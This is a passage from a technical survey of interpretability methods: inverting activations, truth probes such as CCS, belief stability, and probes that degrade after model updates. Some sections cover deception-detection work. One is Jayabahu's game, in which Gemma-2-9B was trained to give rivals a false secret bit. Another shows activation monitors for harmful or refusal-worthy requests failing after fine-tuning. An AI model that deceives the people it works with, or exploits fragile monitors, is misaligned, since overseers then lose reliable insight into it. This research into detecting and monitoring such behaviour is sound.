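SipIt checks only the inner error, which is safe here because injectivity holds for all prompts, including wrong guesses. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) shows how well this check works with a less reliable algorithm, which searches through arbitrary lists of numbers and converts the result to a real token only at the end. It recovered 66.9% of ten-token GPT-2 prompts exactly, and 97.5% with a longer search and more candidates. Most of its mistakes were on common function words, whose embeddings are close to many others. When Słowikowski and Majewski encoded the recovered prompts, the accumulated inner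 error was around $10^{-11}$ for correct ones and roughly ten orders of magnitude larger for wrong ones, so someone without the original text could tell which recoveries had failed. On 100 prompts of the same kind, SipIt made no mistakes and took 0.65 seconds per token.

### Rounding

The proof treats activations as real numbers with unlimited digits, but computers round them. One activation in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, so at 16 bits each it can take at most $2^{65{,}536}$ values. A token from its vocabulary of about 128,000 carries up to 17 bits. Beyond roughly 3,900 tokens, there are more possible prompts than possible activations, so some prompts must produce the same activation. The model accepts prompts more than thirty times that long. Nearly all of these token sequences are gibberish, so the count doesn't show that any two sensible texts produce the same activation. It also applies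 only to a single activation, because keeping the activations at all positions adds 4,096 numbers for each token.

Repetitive text causes trouble much sooner. If attention simply averages a zero followed by a string of ones, the average is 50/51 (0.9804) with fifty ones and 51/52 (0.9808) with fifty-one. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, both round to 251/256. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses!*, prove that in transformers too, repeating the last token once more makes less and less difference as the text grows, if information about position fades with distance. In Gemma 7B, adding one more digit to a string of about fifty identical digits changed the final activation by little more than the rounding error. Adding a comma after every third digit kept the activations apart. These results are consistent with the injectivity theorem, because the distance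 between activations can shrink towards zero without reaching it.

In practice, the effect of rounding also depends on what gets rounded. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions after rounding a model's weights to 4 bits, which produces a slightly different transformer but leaves its activations precise. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) rounded the activations themselves in Llama 3 and Qwen models and found no collisions at 8 bits and a small number at 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers. He also notes that the theorem doesn't cover training with low-precision updates or clipped gradients, both of which are common.

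### One activation for a whole text

Researchers often keep only the last token's activation, since storing one for every token takes a lot of space. In principle, that single activation identifies the whole prompt, but nobody has an efficient exact method for recovering the prompt from it, and approximate methods lose much of the prompt.

In *Rep2Text*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2025) trained an adapter that passes a single activation to a second language model, which writes out the input text. They recovered roughly half of the tokens in 16-token passages from Wikipedia. They preserved the topic better, which another model rated at around 0.9 out of 1 for preservation. With longer passages, they recovered a smaller share of the tokens but still captured the general meaning relatively well.

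*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (Badger, 2026) tests how much of a 512-token text can be recovered from one activation. Badger froze a small transformer, took its last activation for each text, and trained a decoder of similar size to reproduce the text. The decoder got 5.0% of tokens right when the transformer had been trained to predict the next token, and 4.7% when it was untrained. A second architecture also scored 4.7% when untrained, which suggests that the decoder was mostly guessing common tokens. When trained to reproduce their input instead, the transformer reached 33.5% in the same test and the second architecture reached 77.0%, so an activation of this size can hold far more.

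Badger's explanation for the low score is that predicting the next token usually requires only a few of the earlier ones, so training doesn't reward the model for storing the whole text in its last activation. He therefore calls a model invertible only if someone can find the inverse with a reasonable amount of computation, which he sets at about 24 hours on one H100 chip. His next-token predictors are not invertible by this standard, although by the theorem their activations are almost surely unique. Badger's standard is more useful than uniqueness to an auditor who has kept one activation of a long document.

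### Untrained networks pass too

The proof that collisions have zero probability starts with random weights, before the model has seen any text. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for untrained transformers, also ignoring rounding. A transformer that outputs nonsense therefore passes the test of exact recoverability just as a trained one does, so passing is no evidence that a model has learned a useful code. Training also doesn't seem to widen the gaps between different prompts' activations much. Von Strauss trained a small GPT-2 from scratch and found no systematic change in these gaps after adjusting for the overall size of the activations.

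Sutter and colleagues show that the problem extends to some causal tests. In one of their tasks, a sentence introduces Juana and Kristi and stops just before naming the person Kristi gives something to. The model should continue with "Juana". They hypothesised that a model does this by tracking the order in which the names appear. To test this, they learned a reversible map meant to isolate the name order in one part of the activation, then swapped that part between sentences and checked whether the output changed as predicted. A sufficiently flexible map could supply the structure that a model lacked, so the predictions were perfect even for language models with random weights, which can't do the task.

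However, in a model with 410 million parameters, simpler maps began to work as training progressed, and linear maps became nearly perfect only once the model was fully trained. So a test can reveal something about learning if it limits the decoder's flexibility and includes an untrained network for comparison. Badger's experiment did both, which makes the small difference between 5.0% and 4.7% more informative.

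### Present, easy to read, and used

If an activation identifies the prompt, then it also settles every question about the prompt. For any property $q$ of the text, such as whether it has an even number of letters,

$$q(s) = q\big(r^{-1}(r(s))\big)$$

where $r^{-1}$ recovers the text from the activation. Letter parity is therefore "in" the activation, along with whether the third word is a palindrome. Since this holds for every property, the mere presence of information can't show which properties a model has picked out.

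Nikolaou and colleagues argue that when a probe fails, the information is still there. That is right apart from rounding, but the failure does show that the information isn't in a form the probe can read. The form also matters to the model, because its later layers have only the remainder of a single pass and can make little use of information that takes a long search to extract. SipIt, for example, tries well over two thousand candidates to recover ten tokens from Llama-3.1-8B, and each candidate has to go through the model's layers.

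One of the collision tests gives an example of idle information. Nikolaou and colleagues took 10,000 Wikipedia passages and ended each with the same unfinished sentence about a quick brown fox, for which the next word is "dog". All the activations remained distinct, so each still identified its passage, even though the passage had no bearing on the next word.

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends the theorem to a model's output probabilities, which are also almost surely different for any two prompts. Every difference in the input therefore changes the output, perhaps only in the tenth decimal place, so one has to measure how large the change is. Bell compared the directions in which activations differ between prompts with those in which a small change most affects the next token. On a scale where 1 means that the two coincide, five models scored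 between 0.33 and 0.77. Much of what distinguishes one prompt from another thus lies in directions that have relatively little effect on the next prediction, although it may still matter for later tokens.

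## Testing with probes whether truth readings obey logic

To find out whether an activation encodes a statement as true, researchers usually train a probe on statements that people have labelled as true or false. People can't label statements whose truth nobody knows, but logic still provides a partial check on the probe's outputs. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but a probe that classifies both answers as true must be wrong about one of them.

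### Contrast-Consistent Search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, turned this check into a way of training probes called Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS). It requires yes-or-no questions but not their correct answers. From "Are cats mammals?", they make two texts, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No", and record the model's activation for each. The texts differ in their last word and in whether they are true. To stop the probe from detecting the last word, they subtract the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No".

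A linear probe then converts each activation into a number between 0 and 1, meant as the probability that the text is true. If $p^+$ is the number for "Yes" and $p^-$ the number for "No", training minimises the average over all questions of

$$\big[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term penalises inconsistency, and the second penalises a lack of confidence. Suppose the probe outputs 0.9 for "Yes" and 0.2 for "No". These add up to 1.1 instead of 1, so the consistency term is $(0.9 - 0.8)^2 = 0.01$. The confidence term is $0.2^2 = 0.04$, for a total of 0.05. If the probe outputs 0.5 for both, the consistency term is zero but the confidence term is 0.25. Both terms are needed because a probe could get a perfect score by always outputting 0.5 if only consistency counted, or by always outputting 0 if only confidence did.

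The CCS loss is also lower for extreme outputs, regardless of the model's certainty. A pair of 0.6 and 0.4 gives a loss of 0.16, while 0.99 and 0.01 gives 0.0001. The outputs of a CCS probe are therefore poor estimates of the model's certainty.

To answer a question, the probe averages $p^+$ and $1 - p^-$. In the first example this gives 0.85, which means "yes". But swapping the 0.9 and the 0.2 leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss can't determine whether a high output means "true" or "false". Burns and colleagues measured accuracy under both interpretations and kept the higher one.

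Across five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. Asking the models directly, with a correction for bias towards one answer, gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on labelled answers reached 83.7%. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions before the real one to mislead UnifiedQA, the model's accuracy when asked directly fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%.

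### Other features that satisfy the loss

Burns and colleagues argued that few features other than truth would be this consistent. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of the question can be just as consistent. For example, a probe could output 1 for "Yes" and 0 for "No" if the question has an even number of letters, and the reverse if it doesn't. Both terms of the loss would then be zero for every question. The proof shows that such a probe exists, but not that it is linear or that training would find it.

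They therefore tested what training does find. They added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts containing film reviews, then trained CCS probes on the activations of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. The probes' accuracy on whether the review was positive fell to 50%, which is chance. Many of them instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

In a more realistic version, the prompt included a character called Alice's opinion on whether the review was positive or negative, and the probes predicted her opinion. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may only have detected whether Alice's word matched the last word of the text. In a third experiment, Alice gave wrong answers whenever a text was about a company, and almost half of the CCS probes matched her wrong answers on new texts about companies. Requiring probe readings to obey more logical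 rules might not solve this problem, because a character's opinions can be as consistent as knowledge.

Farquhar and colleagues also compared CCS with principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the activations vary most and does not use consistency. The two methods' predictions agreed more often than those of independent methods with the same accuracy would. This suggests that CCS mostly finds whatever is most prominent in the activations, which is sometimes truth.

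*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) describes an even simpler failure. If a researcher subtracts one shared average instead of separate averages for "Yes" and "No", the probe can output nearly 1 for every "Yes" and nearly 0 for every "No". Its outputs are then coherent on every question but don't indicate which answer is true. Its loss is also so low that the usual practice of keeping the lowest-loss training run would select it.

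### Negations and coherent mistakes

Training probes on labelled statements avoids some of these problems but doesn't guarantee coherence. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) describe their earlier tests of probes trained on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France". When they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts dropped from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even if the probes had been trained on some other negated sentences.

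A probe could fail in this way if it tracks how likely a sentence is to occur in ordinary text. Negated statements help separate likelihood from truth because false ones, such as "Beijing is not in China", can look more like ordinary text than true ones. In a discussion of *How well do truth probes generalise?*, one researcher reported a correlation between truth and likelihood of −0.63 for negated statements about cities and −0.89 for those about translations. Yet probes on the activations of LLaMA-2-70B often worked on these statements, so they were tracking more than likelihood.

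*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes trained on simple statements in Llama-3.1-8B also worked on statements joined by "and", but less well on those joined by "or". However, *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) lists likelihood among the things that truth probes may be tracking instead of belief.

Gorbett and colleagues call a coherent mistake a flip. If a probe classifies both "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72" as true, anyone can detect the error without knowing which number is larger. If it classifies only the second statement as true, it has flipped the pair, and no coherence check can detect the error.

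Flips can be common. Gorbett and colleagues trained probes on 15 models and looked at false statements that the probes of two different models both accepted. On BoolQ, a set of questions about short passages, one type of probe was trained on both statements of each pair. With this type, both probes contradicted themselves in only 5% of the shared errors, and both flipped in 73%. With probes trained on only one statement of each pair, the figures were 20% and 50%. Training a probe to be coherent can therefore make a coherence check less useful for finding its remaining errors.

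### Four criteria for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein conclude that coherence is one of four criteria for calling an internal state a belief, along with accuracy, uniformity and use. A state can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree.

Truth readings are accurate if they are mostly right on questions the model should be able to answer. Researchers can test accuracy only on settled facts, such as the locations of cities. On those facts, truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online or being what most Westerners believe.

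Besides handling negation, a coherent probe should give the same truth reading for "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup", and its readings should also be consistent across combinations of statements. Coherence alone doesn't show that a probe tracks truth, because the statements that hold in an imaginary world can be just as coherent as those that hold in ours.

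Checking statements two at a time can also miss contradictions among three or more. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cy each vote yes or no, and a probe rates "Ann and Ben voted differently", "Ben and Cy voted differently" and "Ann and Cy voted differently" as certainly true. Any two of these can be true together, but all three can't. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) checks only pairs in its coherence test and acknowledges this limitation.

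Uniformity means that one way of decoding works across subjects, so a probe trained on statements about cities also works on statements about numbers or plants. Without it, researchers can't apply a probe to questions whose answers they don't know. Herrmann and Levinstein mention weak evidence against uniformity, namely that the direction for truth can differ between affirmative and negated statements about the same cities.

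Use means that the model relies on the state when it produces text. In one example, a model has to advise someone going out in the rain whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If researchers push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false and it then recommends the newspaper, this is evidence of use. The test is hard to apply in general because the right prediction depends on what the model is trying to do, and true beliefs help a model to deceive as well as to inform.

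Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether beliefs must also be stable over time. This matters because a probe's reading can change during a conversation along with the model's answer, as *Not One Belief* (2026) reports.

### Polarity-Aware CCS

A newer version of CCS measures coherence across two opposed statements. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, pair a safe statement, such as "Women are effective leaders in many fields", with a harmful one, such as "Women are too emotional to lead". They add "Yes" and "No" to each, which gives four texts. If $s^+$ and $s^-$ are the probe's outputs for the safe statement with "Yes" and "No", and $h^+$ and $h^-$ are those for the harmful one, their two measures are

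$$\mathrm{PC} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(s^+ - h^-)^2 + (s^- - h^+)^2\big] \cdot \mathrm{sign}(s^+ - h^+) \cdot \mathrm{sign}(h^- - s^-)$$

$$\mathrm{CI} = s^+ h^+ + s^- h^-$$

Polar-Consistency (PC) is based on the idea that agreeing with the safe statement should go with rejecting the harmful one. When this holds, the squared gaps are small, so the ideal PC is zero, although the name suggests that higher is better. PC is negative if the probe favours one statement when "Yes" follows and the other when "No" follows. The Contradiction Index (CI) is high when the probe accepts both statements or rejects both.

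The first four rows below are invented examples from Sadiekh and colleagues. The last applies their formulas to a probe that always outputs 0.5.

| Case | $s^+$ | $s^-$ | $h^+$ | $h^-$ | PC | CI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours the safe statement | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.001 | 0.17 |
| Favours the harmful statement | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.003 | 0.20 |
| Contradicts itself | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.84 | 0.46 | −0.21 | 0.74 |
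| Has no clear preference | 0.00 | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Always outputs 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

Neither measure is enough alone. The probe that always outputs 0.5 has a perfect PC, and the one with no clear preference has the lowest CI. The first two rows have almost the same scores, so even together the measures don't show whether a model favours the safe statement or the harmful one.

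Sadiekh and colleagues tested 16 models with 110 million to 9 billion parameters. One dataset had 622 statement pairs of mixed types, and another had 625 pairs in which one statement negates the other. As a control, they replaced every "not" in the second dataset with the meaningless "ttt". In models with at least 2 billion parameters, switching between the two original datasets changed PC by 0.030 and CI by 0.073 on average. Replacing "not" with "ttt" changed them by 0.274 and 0.322.

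The probes therefore responded to negation, not just to an extra word. However, a direction that tracks social acceptability could produce the same result, because the safe statements are also the acceptable ones. The probes distinguished safe from harmful statements with at least 75% accuracy in only 28% of the larger models' layers and 1.6% of the smaller models' layers. In the larger models' layers that reached this accuracy, the median CI was 0.41, closer to the 0.50 of an uninformative probe than to the 0.17 in the first row.

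### When the probe and the answer disagree

A model may seem to be lying when it affirms a statement that a probe confidently classifies as false. Liu and colleagues separated this pattern from two more innocent kinds of disagreement between model and probe. In confabulation, the model confidently gives a wrong answer while the probe is uncertain. In heterogeneity, the probe does better on some questions and the model on others. Liu and colleagues put "deception" in quotation marks even when the probe was confidently right and the model confidently wrong, since a model could produce this pattern without intending to mislead.

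Much of the probes' advantage came from better calibration, meaning that statements they rated 70% likely to be true were true about 70% of the time. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) also found better calibration in a probe of a newer forecasting model. The average gap between probability and actual frequency was 0.044 for the probe and 0.093 for the model's written forecasts.

Liu and colleagues also averaged the predictions of the probe and the model, using weights chosen on separate questions. On science exam questions, GPT-J was right 84.1% of the time, the probe 88.6%, and the combination 90.5%. This improvement suggests that the model's answer is not just a distorted version of what the probe reads. The researchers used only one prompt wording in each experiment, and they expect that better wordings would change how often each pattern occurs.

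A probe that gets nearly everything backwards does not prove that a model has hidden the truth. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) devised a game in which the prompt contains a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should report it correctly to an ally and falsely to a rival. After training with rewards, Gemma-2-9B gave every rival the wrong bit. A probe trained only on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals, so it ranked almost all of them in reverse.

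With an ally, the true bit and the answer the model should give are always the same, so the probe's training data couldn't determine which of the two it would read. When Jayabahu trained a probe on both kinds of conversation, its AUROC was 1.000. This probe had about twice as many training examples and may have read a copy of the bit from the prompt, but the result shows that the true bit was still in the activations.

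### How much of a reading is output confidence

A coherent reading can also duplicate what the model's output already shows. If a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.9 and "No" a probability of 0.1, a probe that recovers these two numbers has a CCS loss of only 0.01. The probe isn't wrong, but a researcher could have got the same information from the output.

Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, measured this overlap for probes that predict how badly a model will do on the next token. In the smallest GPT-2, the rank correlation between the probe's score and the model's actual error was 0.514. It fell to 0.289 when Carmichael controlled for the highest probability the model gave to any token and for the activation's norm (its length as a vector). Controlling for the probability alone produced nearly all of the drop.

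Across 14 models, these controls removed between 43.8% and 75.8% of the correlation, with an average of 60.3%. GPT-2 was at the low end, losing about 44%. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored only 0.014 on average, so the correlation that remained in GPT-2 was not an artefact of training a probe. About half of that remaining correlation disappeared when Carmichael also controlled for a small network that predicted the error from the final layer, which shows that part of it was still recoverable from the output side.

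The remaining correlation varied widely between models. It was between 0.21 and 0.28 for all Qwen 2.5 models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. For Llama 3.2, it was 0.286 at 1 billion parameters but only 0.091 at 3 billion. In the Pythia family, whose members share a training recipe, it was about 0.10 for the three models with 24 layers and 16 attention heads and at least 0.21 for the other six. In one of those three, the correlation was 0.297 early in training and most of it later disappeared, even as the model's predictions improved. A probe that works on one model may therefore detect little in a closely related one.

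These percentages don't carry over directly to truth probes, because predicting the next token badly is different from representing a false statement as true. Carmichael's probes scored close to chance on fluent falsehoods. Researchers have to measure the size of the overlap separately for each truth probe.

### Controls for a claim of coherence

To support a claim that a model's truth readings are coherent, researchers should test the probe on forms of negation it wasn't trained on. If training used "not", the test could use "it is false that" and opposites such as "larger" and "smaller". Some of the test statements need known answers, because a probe that swaps true and false for both a statement and its negation still gives consistent readings.

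The claim also needs a baseline. This is usually a probe trained on random labels, but CCS doesn't train on labels, so Farquhar and colleagues used probes with random weights instead. Their "Banana" and "Shed" prompts test whether CCS can pick up an irrelevant feature instead of truth. The baseline for CCS is slightly above 50%, because researchers score the probe with each end of its scale counted as "true" and keep the better result. With 400 test questions, coin flips scored this way would average about 52%.

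A confidence control compares the probe's readings with the probabilities the model assigns to its own answers on the same statements. Only information the probe adds beyond these probabilities is evidence of something the output doesn't show.

The remaining control is to change the model's activations directly. Herrmann and Levinstein describe an experiment in which researchers asked a model whether a statement such as "Paris is in France" was true, changed the activation along the supposed truth direction, and checked whether the probabilities of "True" and "False" shifted. An equally large change in a random direction should have much less effect. Researchers can also test the intervention on tasks that depend on a fact without asking about it, such as choosing what to take outside when it is raining. If the change affects only the probabilities of "True" and "False", the direction may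 represent which word to say next rather than what the model treats as true.

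## Testing whether a concept keeps the same code

A probe can pass all of these controls and still fail at another layer, later in a conversation or on a newer version of the model. It works in a new setting only if the model encodes the same content in the same way there. When it fails, the model may no longer encode the information, may encode it in a different form, or may represent different claims as true. Researchers need tests that distinguish these explanations because each requires a different response.

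### An entity as subject and as object

A language model that learns "Tom Smith's wife is Mary Stone" in training can often complete that sentence but fail on "Mary Stone's husband is", a failure called the reversal curse. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, suggest that the model has two separate codes for Mary Stone. The lower layers build one from the tokens of her name when she is the subject, and the upper layers build the other to predict her name when she is the object. Ordinary training doesn't force the two to match, so what the model learns about her in one role may not carry over to the other.

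To test this, they first removed names and gave each entity and each relation its own learned vector. They then trained small transformers on artificial facts with six pairs of inverse relations. The training data contained both directions of every fact for one group of entities but only one direction for another group, and the models had to supply the missing direction. The score was the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right entity always ranks first and 0.5 if it always ranks second. With 50,000 entities in the first group, models with 1 to 18 layers scored between 0.944 and 0.951.

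Wang and Sun then gave each entity a two-token name and trained transformers to predict the tokens, as language models do. Accuracy on the reversed facts was 0.0% at every depth they tried. Transformers can therefore learn to reverse facts, but not when they have to predict the entities' names token by token.

The proposed repair trains the upper layers to predict the vector that the lower layers compute from the object's name, instead of the name's tokens. Training rewards a prediction for being closer to this vector than to the vectors of other entities. The repaired model scored 0.864 with one lower and one upper layer, but only 0.230 with 3 lower and 18 upper layers.

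They attribute this decline to interference between similar names. Suppose that reading two names activates a layer's hidden units with strengths $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and that the layer turns these into the concept vectors $a$ and $b$. If $L$ is the training error and $\eta$ the step size, one training step changes $a$ by

$$\Delta a = -\eta \lVert \alpha \rVert^2 \frac{\partial L}{\partial a} - \eta\, (\alpha^\top \beta) \frac{\partial L}{\partial b}$$

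The first term is the correction intended for $a$, and the second is interference from the correction for $b$. If $\alpha = (1,1,0)$ and $\beta = (0,1,1)$, then $\lVert\alpha\rVert^2 = 2$ and $\alpha^\top\beta = 1$, so the correction for $b$ has half the weight of $a$'s own. A very wide layer that gives each name nearly its own entry removes the overlap, and it raised the repaired model's scores considerably. Adding the same layer to ordinary token-predicting transformers didn't help, which suggests that the mismatch between subject and object codes has to be fixed first.

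The evidence for that mismatch is still indirect. Wang and Sun infer it from the success of a training objective that removes it, but that objective also frees the model from predicting tokens. A more direct test would be to train a probe to identify entities in the subject role and apply it to the same entities in the object role. The repair also requires knowing where in the model the concept vectors are, and the wide layer would hinder learning if one entity had several names.

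### Answers decoded from middle layers

The logit lens takes the matrix that turns a model's final activation into token scores and applies it to an earlier layer, as if the model had stopped there. Xie, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Reasoning in Language Models with Internal Consistency*, used it to measure how far the earlier layers agree with the final answer. If $\hat{y}^\ell$ is the answer decoded from layer $\ell$ of a model with $L$ layers, the internal consistency is

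$$\frac{1}{L-1} \sum_{\ell=1}^{L-1} \mathbb{1}\{\hat{y}^\ell = \hat{y}^L\}$$

For example, if a 32-layer model answers "True" and 24 of the 31 earlier layers also give "True", the score is about 0.77.

In tests of older models (Llama-2 and Mistral) on true-or-false questions, chains of thought that led to wrong answers typically had lower internal consistency scores. Xie and colleagues then sampled 40 chains per question and weighted each chain's vote by its score. This consistently beat an unweighted vote and the other methods they compared, with gains of 1.8% to 4.9% depending on the model. But asking for a chain of thought lowered internal consistency even though it made the answers more accurate, so a low score doesn't always mean a worse answer.

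Layers can also appear to disagree because the lens decodes some of them badly. On one dataset, the second-to-last layer of Llama-2-7B gave "True" a probability above 90% whatever the question. Xie and colleagues corrected for this by balancing the answers separately at each layer. This removes a bias towards one answer but doesn't help if a layer stores the answer in directions that the final matrix doesn't decode.

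Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found signs of such a change in format in Qwen-2.5-7B. Dingeto took 316 details that a written description of an activation had got wrong and checked whether two decoders ranked the true word among their top 50. The logit lens did so for none at layer 15 and 10.1% at layer 27. Linear probes trained for each layer did so for 5.4% at layer 15 and 6.0% at layer 27. The probes recovered about as much of the information at both depths, whereas the lens results alone would suggest that it appears only near the end.

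The effect of changing a text's format can also depend on the layer. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* trained truth probes for Llama 3.3 70B on plain text and tested them on statements in a chat template. The probes had an AUROC of 0.92 at layer 56 but were at chance at layers 24 to 30.

### Truth readings during a conversation

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, took yes-or-no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" and appended each possible answer in turn. They then trained a linear probe on the activations of Gemma 3 27B at the word "Yes" or "No" to distinguish factual answers from non-factual ones. To see how well the probe separates them at different points in a conversation, they compute the margin

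$$\sum_i \big[\phi(q_i, a_i^+) - \phi(q_i, a_i^-)\big]$$

where $\phi$ is the probe's raw score, $a_i^+$ is the factual answer to question $q_i$, and $a_i^-$ is the other answer. A negative margin means that the probe gets the answers backwards overall.

They first told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it two examples of reversed answers. The margin became negative, and the model's accuracy on general questions fell from 99.0% to 11.8%. The probe might therefore have been tracking which answer the model was supposed to give. To rule this out, they trained a new probe on questions with and without the opposite-day prompt, so that only factuality predicted the label in both cases.

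The new probe's readings also reversed in longer conversations, but only on some topics. The researchers replayed one conversation in which a model discusses its own consciousness and another in which it explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. The margin became negative for questions on the conversation's topic but stayed roughly the same for general science questions. After the chakra conversation, the model's accuracy fell from 77.8% to 0% on chakra questions but was still 95.0% on general questions.

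If the conversation had reversed the whole truth direction, the readings for the general questions should have reversed too. They did not, so it is more likely that the direction kept its meaning and the model now treated the chakra claims as factual, at least for the role it was playing. Lampinen and colleagues also favour a role-play explanation. When they used a script in which two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious, the readings switched back and forth with the speaker. Stories clearly presented as fiction had much less effect.

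Some of Lampinen and colleagues' results do not fit a stable code. In an empty prompt, steering along one direction made Gemma more likely to answer "yes" to chakra questions, but after the conversation the same steering made "no" more likely. That direction came from activations before the answer, so it was not the truth probe's direction. Results also depend on the method used to find a direction. Of 100 CCS probes, 70 classified general questions with at least 90% accuracy in an empty prompt, but many of those did worse than chance on general questions after a long conversation. The researchers tested only a few conversations, and a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters showed little change.

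Role-play doesn't always move truth readings this much. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* reports that Llama 3.3 70B, when prompted to be historical figures such as Darwin, answered every question about its identity in character. But false claims that the character would have believed had readings close to those of other false claims. Results were similar whether the claims appeared in the user's turn or the model's own, so placement probably doesn't explain the difference from Gemma. One remaining difference is that the replayed conversations contained earlier messages in which Gemma seemed to have made the claims itself.

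### Measuring how easily a belief gives way

In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) tested 21 models with invented statements such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates". They put 100 of these in the prompt and asked whether a true statement was correct. The retraction rate is the share of true statements that a model accepted without the invented statements in the prompt but rejected with them. For statements about cities, the median rate was 0.51. It was 0.27 when the prompt instead used fictional places that the models had probably seen in training, such as Bikini Bottom.

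Dies and colleagues also report much lower rates for internal representations, below 0.02 for cities and below 0.08 in all three subject areas. However, they used a different operation to get these figures, relabelling the invented statements as true and retraining the probe on the same activations. The low rates show that the boundary between true and untrue statements hardly depends on how one labels the invented ones. They don't show how the activations change when a prompt contains those statements.

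*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* does put the extra statement in the text. For each statement $P$ that a probe classifies as true, the researchers have the model process sentences of the form "Given $x$, $P$" and read the probability of $P$ from the activations. The stability of $P$ is

$$\gamma(P) = \frac{\text{number of statements } x \text{ for which } \Pr(P \mid x) > t}{\text{number of statements } x}$$

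where $x$ runs over all other statements that the probe doesn't classify as false, and $t$ is the lowest probability of any statement it classifies as true. Across 12 models, the median of the average scores was 0.88 for cities, 0.74 for word definitions and 0.71 for medical uses of drugs.

The researchers then paired statements with similar initial probabilities and challenged the model's answer to each three times. In 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject, the model's confidence changed more on average for the less stable statements. Only 11 of these differences were clearly above zero, and one of the 36 was clearly below. A second way of estimating $\Pr(P \mid x)$ produced similar rankings but scores much closer to 1, so a score of 0.88 is meaningful only relative to other scores from the same method.

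### Probes that stop working during training

Further training can break a probe even if the model keeps the information. Dingeto trained small transformers on artificial stories and fitted probes to read details of each story from the activations. The probes fell to near-chance performance within 1,500 further training steps. They also failed completely on models trained from a different random start.

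Dingeto then ran the same texts through both versions and used about 7,000 pairs of activations to fit an affine map, which multiplies an activation by a matrix $A$ and adds a constant vector $b$. The usual way to fit one is to minimise

$$\sum_i \lVert A h_i^{\text{new}} + b - h_i^{\text{old}} \rVert^2$$

where $h_i^{\text{old}}$ and $h_i^{\text{new}}$ are the two activations for text $i$. The old probe then reads $A h^{\text{new}} + b$. This requires no labels, only the same texts in both models. It restored the probes' original performance in all nine cases. Three of these paired a separately trained model with its own later version, and six paired models with different random starts.

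A rotation in two dimensions shows how a probe can fail on an intact code. Let a statement's activation be $(t, s)$, where $t$ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and $s$ is 3 for statements about cities and −3 for statements about numbers. The probe calls a statement true if the first coordinate is positive, and it is always right. Now suppose that training turns every activation by 90 degrees:

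$$(t, s) \to (-s, t)$$

A true statement about a city moves from $(1,3)$ to $(-3,1)$, and a false one moves from $(-1,3)$ to $(-3,-1)$. The probe classifies both as false, and it classifies every statement about numbers as true. With equal numbers of true and false statements, its accuracy is 50%, even though the second coordinate now separates true statements from false ones perfectly.

If $R$ is the rotation and $w$ the old probe's weights, the new weights should be $Rw$, because

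$$(Rw)^\top (Rh) = w^\top R^\top R h = w^\top h$$

If a concept's code changes and later layers adjust their weights to match, the model produces exactly the same output as before, but a fixed probe becomes useless.

Even a small rotation can do this. After a rotation by $\theta$, the first coordinate is $t\cos\theta - s\sin\theta$. Since $s$ is three times as large as $t$, topic determines the sign once $\tan\theta$ exceeds $1/3$, at about 18 degrees. Slight changes in the directions of strong properties can therefore disrupt a probe for a weaker one.

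In Dingeto's models, rotation was only part of the change. The best rotation recovered about half of the lost accuracy. Recovering nearly all of it also required stretching or skewing the activations along about 16 to 64 directions.

### Repair in larger models and its limits

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) found similar failures in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, using probes for harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal data and requests the model should refuse. Storing the models' numbers at lower precision reduced the AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 0.8% to 3.3% of tests, while fine-tuning with small add-on matrices did so in 43% to 54%. Across all updates, probes for personal data were the most fragile, with drops this large in 57% of tests, compared with 8% for refusal probes.

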